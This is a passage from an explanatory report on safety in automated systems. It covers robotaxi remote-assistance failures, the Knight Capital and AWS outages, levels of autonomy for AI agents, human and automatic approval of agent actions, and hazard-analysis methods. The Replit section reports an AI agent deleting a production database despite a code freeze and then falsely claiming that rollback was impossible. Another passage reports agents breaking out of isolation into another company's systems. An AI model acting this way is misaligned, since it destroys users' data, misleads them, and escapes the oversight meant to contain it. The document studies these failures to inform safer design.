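$$\frac{(\lambda - \mu)\,t}{\mu}$$

minutes for its turn. Suppose 70 people take 30 seconds per request, so they clear 140 a minute, and 200 arrive. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting and a new one will wait for more than four minutes. If the arrivals then fall to 100 a minute, the staff need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

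The result depends heavily on the time each request takes.

| Time per request | Cleared per minute | Waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 210 | None | Very short |
| 30 s | 140 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| 40 s | 105 | 950 | 9 minutes |
| 60 s | 70 | 1,300 | 18.6 minutes |

These rates are invented and don't reconstruct what happened in San Francisco. The figure of 70 people dates from two months after the blackout and covers Waymo's whole fleet. It also includes the team that handles collisions and talks to the police, so fewer than 70 would have been free to answer questions about dark signals in one city.

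Another flaw makes the calculation too pessimistic. A car waiting for an answer doesn't reach the next dark signal, so it sends fewer new requests. Suppose 829 cars send 200 requests a minute when none of them is waiting. As cars get stuck, that rate falls, and once about 250 cars are waiting or getting help, it matches the 140 requests a minute that staff can answer. The backlog then stops growing, and each car gets its answer in a little under two minutes.

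However, stopped cars can also generate requests. If a taxi waits in a traffic lane, another taxi may come up behind it, find the lane blocked and send a request of its own. Suppose the dark signals cause 100 requests a minute, comfortably within the staff's capacity, but each request leads on average to $r$ more. The total is then

$$\frac{100}{1 - r}.$$

With $r = 0.2$ this comes to 125 a minute, which 70 people can still handle. A backlog builds up once $r$ exceeds about 0.29, and at $r = 0.4$ the total is 167 a minute. The value of $r$ also rises with waiting time, because a car that blocks a lane for three minutes gets in the way of more cars than one that blocks it for ten seconds. A short surge can therefore slow replies enough to keep the backlog going after the surge has passed.

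In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who specialises in automated driving, saw signs of this in pictures of the blackout, which showed some robotaxis blocking others. He had also noticed poor systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry, and warned that they could cause "spiraling delays" worse than a staff shortage alone would. If four taxis are in line at a junction and agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they may deal with the three cars at the back first, even though none of those can move until the front car does. A dispatch system that treats each car separately cannot identify the request that would free all four.

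A long stop can also drain a car's battery. On 4 July 2026, several Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of charge and needed towing, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

After the blackout, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It also built a way to mark a whole district as having no power, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At the March hearing, it reported that it had improved its staffing for large incidents, but gave no numbers.

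Reducing the requests is probably the better remedy. Halving them has the same effect on the backlog as doubling the staff, and nobody has to be on call. But the confirmation was a safety check, and a car that no longer requests it relies entirely on its own reading of the junction. Waymo argues that its cars read dead signals confidently in most situations, and the 7,000 crossings support this, although agents had confirmed some of them. Another option is a time limit, after which the car could, for example, clear the junction and park. With a limit of 30 seconds, a slow answer would delay the passenger without blocking an ambulance.

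### The school bus in Austin

During the blackout, remote help answered late. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which remote help gave a Waymo car a wrong answer, in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026.

At about 7:55 am, a school bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no collision.

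The preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent gave that answer. Markey's office raises the possibility that the agent had no American driving licence, or that a slow connection delivered outdated information. Neither explanation is very persuasive. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's staff without American licences work in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second is also unlikely to have mattered, because the stop arms were still extended when the car drove off.

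The wording of the prompt may have contributed, though this is speculation. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could answer either. Waymo also measures its agents on both speed and accuracy.

Markey's office thinks the incident casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. This is fair, but the claim is stronger for some kinds of advice than others. If an agent suggests a path through a parked car, the software can detect the car and reject the path. It can't check the answer about the bus in the same way, because it sent the question when its own sensors couldn't settle the matter.

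It could still take into account that agents make mistakes. Suppose the software puts the probability that the signals are active at $p = 0.7$, and agents answer this kind of question wrongly with probability $e = 0.01$. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

$$\frac{pe}{pe + (1-p)(1-e)} = \frac{0.007}{0.007 + 0.297} \approx 2.3\%.$$

Whether 2.3% is low enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the designers consider it 1,000 times worse to pass a loading school bus than to wait for no reason, the car should go only when the probability that the bus is loading is below about 0.1%. One "No" from a fairly reliable agent isn't enough. A second "No" from another agent would lower the probability to about 0.02% if the two make their mistakes independently, but they may not if both are looking at the same unclear picture.

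The car could also have stayed where it was until the bus left. With nobody aboard, the delay would have mattered little. The car was already behaving safely and correctly when it requested help, and the remote assistance led it to break the law.

Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier over similar encounters with school buses. In November 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that federal regulators were asking whether the fix had worked.

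### The stoppage in Wuhan

Late on 31 March 2026, cars belonging to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan and couldn't move. The next day, the police blamed a "system failure" and said no one was injured. They were still investigating the cause, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected. Passengers could open the doors, but some were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some spent nearly two hours inside.

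Press accounts give more detail than the police did. In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, put the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100. It said the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. The article doesn't name a source for this explanation. It is plausible because it fits what witnesses saw, but it is a press account, not an official finding.

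Reports of collisions also differ. The Chinese article mentions several rear-end crashes by drivers who couldn't avoid the stopped cars. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), from the Korean trade press, also relays reports of rear-end collisions, and of emergency call buttons that didn't work. Police said nobody was injured, which is consistent with these reports if the collisions were minor.

The share of the fleet that stopped is also unclear. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Apollo Go has more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, so 100 stopped cars would be about a tenth of them. If the cloud connection did fail, it presumably failed for only some of the cars, or most of the fleet was parked at the time.

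If the press explanation is right, the cars' fallback worked as designed, but the design was poor. Stopping in a traffic lane may be tolerable for one car with a broken sensor, but it is much worse when a hundred cars stop together, because crews can't reach them all at once. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour approach each stopped car from behind, and one in 20,000 hits it. The city has ten crews, and each needs 15 minutes to move a car. If 100 cars stop on 100 different days, each is in the road for 15 minutes, and the expected total is 1.25 crashes. If all 100 stop on the same evening, the average car is in the road for over 80 minutes, and the expected total rises to about 6.9. In reality, traffic would slow and crashes would become less likely, but other vehicles, including ambulances, would be stuck in the jam.

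The definition of a minimal risk condition doesn't exclude a stop in a live lane. Smith has argued for years that SAE's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at Level 3, because a Level 4 car has to reach a safe state without anyone's help. He was writing about Waymo, but the argument applies at least as well to Wuhan.

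San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China suspended new robotaxi authorisations for several months after the stoppage and resumed them in July.

### The Cruise accident

The cars in Wuhan would have been safer if they had moved out of traffic, but moving can also be dangerous. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco moved out of traffic with a pedestrian underneath it.

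A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. In a recall report the following month, Cruise told federal regulators that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull out of traffic. California's regulators withdrew Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

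Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a stopped car can cause another crash, but not when somebody is under the car or caught on it. A human driver who had just hit a pedestrian would know roughly where she was, or at least that she had disappeared from view, and would normally get out and look. The Cruise car had no equivalent way to check, so whether it pulled over depended entirely on how its software classified the impact.

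One remedy is to keep the car stationary after any collision that might involve a person until its sensors or a remote agent can establish that the space around and beneath it is clear. On a fast road, however, a stationary car may be hit from behind.

A more recent collision went better. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. But Waymo told Markey that its cars are meant to pull over after a collision whether or not an agent has confirmed it, so they still need some other way to detect a person underneath.

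### What each design took for granted

| Incident | Assumption that failed | Could the designers have listed it? | Would more human involvement have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | An agent will be free within seconds | Yes, power cuts are familiar | More agents would have shortened the waits; fewer requests would have too |
| Austin, 2026 | The agent's answer is more reliable than the car's caution | Yes, people give wrong answers | A second opinion might have, if independent |
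| Wuhan, 2026, on the press account | Stopping in the lane is safe enough after a lost connection | Yes, connections often fail | Remote help couldn't have reached the cars; people on board could have moved them |
| Cruise, 2023 | The software can tell when it is safe to move after a collision | Yes, though the exact sequence was unusual | A driver would probably have checked; a remote agent could have, if the car had waited |

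All of these failures can have ordinary causes. Waymo called the blackout "a novel challenge" in its filing, while Smith considered the conditions unusual but foreseeable. Smith's view is more convincing, because he and another legal scholar, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee had also recommended planning for such emergencies.

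Whether the backlog was novel in the strict sense depends on what Waymo's hazard analysis covered before the blackout. The company must have listed dark traffic signals, because it had a procedure for them. It may also have listed a surge of requests but underestimated its size, or it may have considered only one car and one agent at a time and missed the possibility of a backlog.

More staff would have helped with some of these failures but not others. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Reuters after the blackout that the government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would shorten a queue in San Francisco, but they wouldn't make individual answers more accurate and couldn't help a car with no connection. A driver in each car would have avoided the backlog and could have moved the stranded taxis in Wuhan. It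 is less clear that a driver would have helped in Austin, where five other vehicles, all ordinary passenger cars, also passed the school bus while it was loading.

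## Software that acts without approval: automated operations and AI agents

A driverless taxi can stop when something goes wrong, although it may then block an ambulance. Software that trades shares or runs a data centre may have no safe way to stop. If a trading program halts halfway through a set of orders, its owner may be left with unwanted shares. If a cloud service halts, the businesses that depend on it halt too.

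Software can also do far more damage before anyone reacts. A program can send over a thousand orders in the second it takes a van to travel 20 metres. Programs are also easy to copy, so a faulty one can soon be running on many machines.

People can reverse some of what software does. An engineer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can recall a published password or cancel a completed sale to a stranger.

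Software can often delay an action until an operator approves it. A driver has only a couple of seconds to react to an obstacle in the road, but a command to delete a file can stay on a screen until the next morning. Operators therefore have plenty of time to decide if they approve actions beforehand, but may have almost none if they only watch.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012, software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

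Knight's order router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, in which a counter stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete if it was switched on.

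In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had activated Power Peg. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag then activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

From about 8:01 am on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the faulty code processed 212 customer orders and produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at roughly 1,500 a second.

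Senior staff noticed the problem at the opening, when a large position began to build in an account for trades that Knight couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. At a steady rate of growth, these positions would have passed the $2 million limit within the first second.

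Staff then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Anyone with the authority to disconnect the router could have limited the loss, but the SEC found that Knight had no procedure specifying when staff should do so. The router also had no automatic check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. Because such a check needs no information about Power Peg, it could have detected that 212 orders had become millions even though nobody had foreseen this fault.

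The mechanism of the accident was new, as far as the order shows. When Knight reviewed its controls, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, and it never considered a malfunction inside the router. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but didn't check whether others could send erroneous orders. After the router accident, it agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

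### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the directory entry for DynamoDB in northern Virginia became empty, and programs could no longer find the database.

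According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, automation had emptied the entry. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan specifying which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently so that updates continue if one copy fails. Before it starts, each Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes plans much older than its own.

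That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. The plan numbers below are invented, but the sequence follows AWS's account.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | DynamoDB's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, then meets long delays | Not yet involved | Plan 99 |
| 2 | Still working through other entries | Applies plan 120 to every entry | Plan 120 |
| 3 | Reaches DynamoDB's entry and applies plan 100 | Begins deleting old plans | Plan 100 |
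| 4 | Continues | Deletes plan 100 because it is so old | Empty |

This is a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes act in a particular order. The slow Enactor's check was correct in step 1 but out of date by step 3. Requiring an operator to approve every step might not have prevented the accident, because deleting a very old plan looks like routine cleanup. The redundancy also made the accident possible, because the fault required more than one Enactor. Perrow had warned that safety devices can cause accidents in this way.

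The automation couldn't repair the entry because deleting the plan in use had left the system in an inconsistent state, and none of the three Enactors could apply a newer plan. This was a common-cause failure, so having three copies didn't help. Engineers found the source of the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 am.

The recovery then caused further trouble. Another AWS system has to renew a "lease" with each physical server before the server can accept new work, and many leases had expired during the outage. The system started so many renewals at once that they timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. This backlog stopped the system from making any progress, whereas the one in San Francisco made taxis wait longer for answers. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and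 restarted selected machines, which restored the leases by 5:28 am.

Later that morning, an automatic health check tested new virtual machines before their network settings had arrived. It sometimes classified working equipment as faulty and removed it from service, until engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 am. AWS's customer support site also failed. Its designers had set it to bypass a system that held account data if that system didn't respond, but the system returned invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

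AWS says the disruption ended at 2:20 pm, although some customers' database clusters took until the next morning to recover. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. AWS can hardly do without such automation for long, because DynamoDB's hundreds of thousands of directory records need frequent updates.

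### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Knight's router and AWS's Enactors followed procedures that engineers had written. In an AI agent, a language model chooses the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database. The agent's designers can't list every sequence of actions beforehand, so they often rely on the user to catch mistakes.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement. It names each of five levels after the user's role. The table's example is an agent that removes duplicate entries from a customer database.

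| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the records between them, and the user can take over the agent's share |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks which of two addresses to keep; the user can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, except when it needs a password or permission to delete |
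| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its log or switch it off |

The names can be confusing because an older scale described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also has a "consultant", but on that scale the consultant is the AI.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Designers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a simple one run unattended. They also distinguish autonomy from the power an agent gets from its tools. An agent that can use only a calculator may run unsupervised all day and do little harm, so the level alone is a poor measure of risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones, which is reasonable as long as an assessor also considers what the agent can access.

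The approver may not be a person either. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, including another AI agent. A company could therefore describe its agent as Level 4 even if no human reviews anything.

The proposed test for autonomy fits awkwardly with the rest of the scheme. An evaluator first gives the agent a task with no help, then adds user involvement until the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds alone counts as Level 5. The test measures how little help the agent needs, so a capable agent could score 5 even if its designers make it request approval for everything.

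### What approval leaves to other safeguards

A user who must approve each command before it runs can prevent any harm that she recognises in time, but she may have to find one dangerous command among hundreds of safe ones.

An operator who approves an agent's plan reads a short description once, before the work begins. She can question the plan's purpose and notice missing steps, such as a backup. But a description like "remove duplicate customers" doesn't specify which commands the agent will run, and the agent may depart from the plan when something goes wrong. The surrounding software therefore has to enforce permissions, which limit what the agent can do. For example, it could let the agent mark duplicates but not delete them.

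If an operator only observes, she learns what the agent has done from a log. She can press the off switch, but a deletion may finish before the log entry appears on her screen. Safety then depends on preventing serious damage in advance or repairing it.

Isolating an agent helps prevent accidents. The agent works on a separate copy of the database, and a person or program inspects the result before it reaches the real database. Isolation can fail, however. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

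Repair relies on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the system's state, and rollback, which restores one of them. Suppose the last checkpoint was at noon, the agent deletes some customer records at 3 pm and somebody notices at 5 pm. Rolling the whole database back to noon recovers the records but discards five hours of genuine orders. It also can't unsend an email that the agent has already sent.

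### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people without programming experience create software. SaaStr says the agent deleted a live production database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr says that the agent "panicked" and ran the destructive commands after its queries returned empty results, but nobody has established why the model chose those commands.

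The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. Nothing in Replit's system enforced it, and the agent still had permission to change the database. Lemkin also hadn't realised that his preview version and the live app shared one database. He knew the general danger, because in a post reproduced by LatestLY he recalled a technical chief's first rule, never to touch the production database. Professional developers routinely keep test and live data apart, so this mechanism was already familiar in the industry.

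The agent then wrongly reported that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described how to roll back database changes, but according to SaaStr the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation. Another user might have believed the agent and given up on data that still existed.

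Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Fortune (2025) reports that he announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes without risking live code. Separating the databases is the most useful change, because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze.

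Recovering data still requires knowing the procedure and its time limit. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a separate restore procedure for production databases, with 7 or 28 days of history depending on the customer's plan. Someone who discovers a deletion after a month may be too late to restore the data.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which sells the programming agent Claude Code and so benefits when customers trust it with longer tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code and nearly a million tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A "turn" lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

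| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for newer users, over 40% by a user's 750th session |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Median length of a turn | About 45 seconds |
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
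| Other companies' tool calls with some human involvement | 73% |
| Other companies' tool calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

Most unattended work was therefore brief, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. Claude made these classifications itself, and the researchers could not inspect the underlying data because of privacy rules. Humans were involved in 67% of tool calls on highly complex tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot, compared with 87% on the simplest.

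Experienced users approved less but interrupted more, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of active monitoring. This is plausible, though longer or harder turns would also give users more reasons to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions users noticed.

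Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run individual actions but rejected 39% of plans. The high approval rate is consistent with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through each tester's coding session, a research company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the complacency that researchers have found in people who monitor other kinds of automation.

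Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a separate program acts as a run-time monitor that checks each of the agent's actions and can block it.

| Result for the dangerous command | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automatic check blocked it | 137 |
| Only the automatic check blocked it | 800 |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 |
| Neither blocked it | 110 |

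The automatic check caught 89%, and adding the tester would have raised this to just under 90%. The gap is large enough to make the result hard to dismiss, but the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. The comparison also leaves out safe commands that the check blocked by mistake, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Every copy of the check may share the same blind spots, as identical vans may.

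Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans in August 2026 and announced in October that it would extend the mode to most of its Claude apps. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

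*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as users give up control. Its central concern is agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. Developers who decide which code an agent can use can block dangerous functions, such as communication with outsiders, but an agent that writes new code can create security breaches they didn't foresee. Actions that are safe individually can also cause harm in combination. These are good reasons to expect accidents to happen in new ways, although the paper reviews research, products and news and doesn't measure accident rates.

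Part of the dispute is about definitions. Mitchell and colleagues' scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level. Claude Code does this even when a person approves every command, and that approval would place it no higher than Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents don't exist yet, so it must use a stricter definition. A ban on agents that run their own code would affect many products already in use, far more than a ban on agents that nobody can redirect.

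Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous agents that remain under some human control. They cite a 1980 false alarm in which American computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The example supports human judgment, but those people had independent information. A user who approves an agent's command may see only the command and the agent's own explanation.

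Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as a closed test environment or material so complex that a user's intervention would add errors. They also list "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers as an unsolved problem, and the experiment with paid testers suggests the problem is serious.

That evidence weakens the case for approving every action, but it doesn't justify removing people's power to stop an agent. Mitchell and colleagues ask for reliable overrides and clear boundaries, neither of which requires constant approval. Anthropic similarly argues that people should be able to intervene when it matters. Knight's staff could intervene, but the firm still lost hundreds of millions of dollars while they looked for the cause. The power to stop a fast system is useful only if somebody knows when to use it.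 Otherwise, software has to stop the system first.

Designers could require approval only for irreversible actions. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands, of which five are irreversible and one of those five is dangerous. If the user reviews all 200, the dangerous command will probably come after the fiftieth, when the testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands. If she reviews only the five, her chance of catching it may be closer to the testers' early rate of 17%. That is more than three times as high, but she would still miss the command about five times in six.

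The software would also have to identify the five commands correctly, and Feng and colleagues say that how to decide which actions are consequential is another open problem. Lemkin's app used the same database for testing and live data, so a deletion that would have been harmless in a separate test database destroyed live records.

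## Looking for unforeseen accidents before deployment

A designer could have anticipated the Replit deletion by considering what the agent might do if it ignored an instruction. Hazard-analysis methods help engineers think of such possibilities systematically. Each method starts from something the engineers already have, such as a parts list or a diagram of who controls what, and this starting point largely determines which accidents they find.

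### Three ways to search

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component could fail and trace the effects of each failure up to the whole system. They often score each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system, with scores from 1 to 5. A software defect that prevents the switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker who impersonates one of the car's measuring devices scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. Both have the highest severity score, but the attack ranks last in the analysis because the analyst thought it very unlikely, so the ranking is wrong if that guess is wrong.

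FMEA also considers one cause at a time and generally misses accidents in which every component works. Engineers often add fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of events that could produce it, but they have to think of the accident first.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry of the 1960s, starts from the intended behaviour. A team applies guide words such as "more", "less", "early" and "late" to each part of the design. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) suggests how to adapt this to a machine's perception. For example, the guide word "part of" could mean that the software detects only part of an object. The guidance also proposes new guide words, including "erroneous but credible", for information that is wrong but believable.

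HAZOP can miss accidents that happen when a system works as designed. In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) trace this to the method's basic assumption that accidents come from deviations. If the van fills the whole hospital bay as its designers intended, the team has no deviation to find.

According to *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013), System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) has the same goal as other hazard analysis methods, but it is based on Leveson's theory that accidents come from inadequate control. Engineers start with a diagram of the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. They then look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, even if everything works as designed. They can miss anything that isn't in the diagram.

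### An STPA example: permission to proceed

The driverless van has reached roadworks that close its lane. It stops and sends a remote assistant a request to pass the cones on the wrong side of the road. If she replies "proceed", the van may use the oncoming lane.

STPA has four steps. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the van being in the oncoming lane when a car approaches. Next, they draw the control structure, in which the assistant instructs the van's software, the software commands the steering and brakes, and video and status messages travel back to her. Then they use four categories to find unsafe versions of each instruction. Finally, they work out what could cause those unsafe versions.

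| The instruction is | Dangerous situation | Possible cause | Resulting safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given wrongly | A car is approaching | A parked digger hides the car from the van's cameras | The van must have a clear view along the lane before it moves |
| Not given | An ambulance can't get past the waiting van | Every assistant is busy | The van must wait where others can pass |
| Given too late | The road crew has begun to let oncoming traffic through | The software accepts a reply based on an old picture | Each instruction must expire after a set time |
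| Withdrawn too soon | The van is halfway past the cones | The assistant sees a worker step out and cancels, and the software stops the van | The van must leave the oncoming lane if it can do so safely |

The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin belongs in the first row. The last row shows the advantage of STPA most clearly, because nothing in it malfunctions. The assistant is right to worry about the worker, and the software follows her instruction. An FMEA would probably miss this case. A HAZOP team might find it by applying the guide word "early" to the end of the permission, provided that their design description mentions that the permission can be withdrawn.

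Engineers then have to analyse the new requirements too. A van that hurries out of the oncoming lane could drive towards the worker, so the phrase "if it can do so safely" hides a difficult decision for the software.

The analysis is also limited to what the diagram shows. Engineers have to draw the whole fleet, the dispatch system and the shared pool of assistants to discover that several vans at the same roadworks could delay one another's replies. Heikkilä and colleagues found it very hard to check that a control structure included everything necessary at the right level of detail.

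### Different methods on the same system

Heikkilä and colleagues did their own comparison on a system much like the van, in which autonomous carriers moved containers around a port on roads shared with lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers applied STPA and two others applied HAZOP. The teams agreed on a description of the system beforehand and took about the same time.

The HAZOP and STPA teams found mostly similar scenarios, especially commands that came late or in the wrong order. This isn't surprising, since HAZOP's usual guide words resemble STPA's four categories. STPA helped more with hazards that arise when a system works as designed, and with checking whether a machine had carried out a command. The researchers judged the methods from experience and didn't compare the number of scenarios, so the study can't show how much either team missed.

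In Sulaman and colleagues' study, one researcher applied STPA to the collision avoidance system and identified 22 hazards. A second applied FMEA without reviewing the first one's results and identified 21 failure modes. The researchers concluded that the two methods gave similar results. Comparing the lists took judgment. After the first researcher matched the entries, the second noticed a shared hazard that the first had missed.

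In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) found a larger difference. They divided 21 students into three groups and had them apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA but needed more time, and they found the three methods about equally easy to use. The number of requirements is an imperfect measure of success because a method that encourages people to write more will score well even if some of the requirements don't prevent any accidents.

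Other comparisons also favour STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates it above functional hazard analysis, an older method that examines what happens when a system's functions fail. Teikari, who reviewed methods for use in nuclear control systems, reports that in some systems STPA has revealed faults that traditional methods missed.

But STPA can also miss hazards. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces an extended version, DeepSTPA, which also covers the development of machine-learning components. In the paper's comparison, ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, although DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer.

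Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) claims that in every comparison, STPA has found everything the traditional methods found, and more. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that the handbook gives no direct references for this. The evidence supports adding STPA where people and software exchange commands, but it doesn't support dropping the other methods. A parts list is still a good place to start looking for component failures, such as a chip burning out.

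### Why a long list can be incomplete

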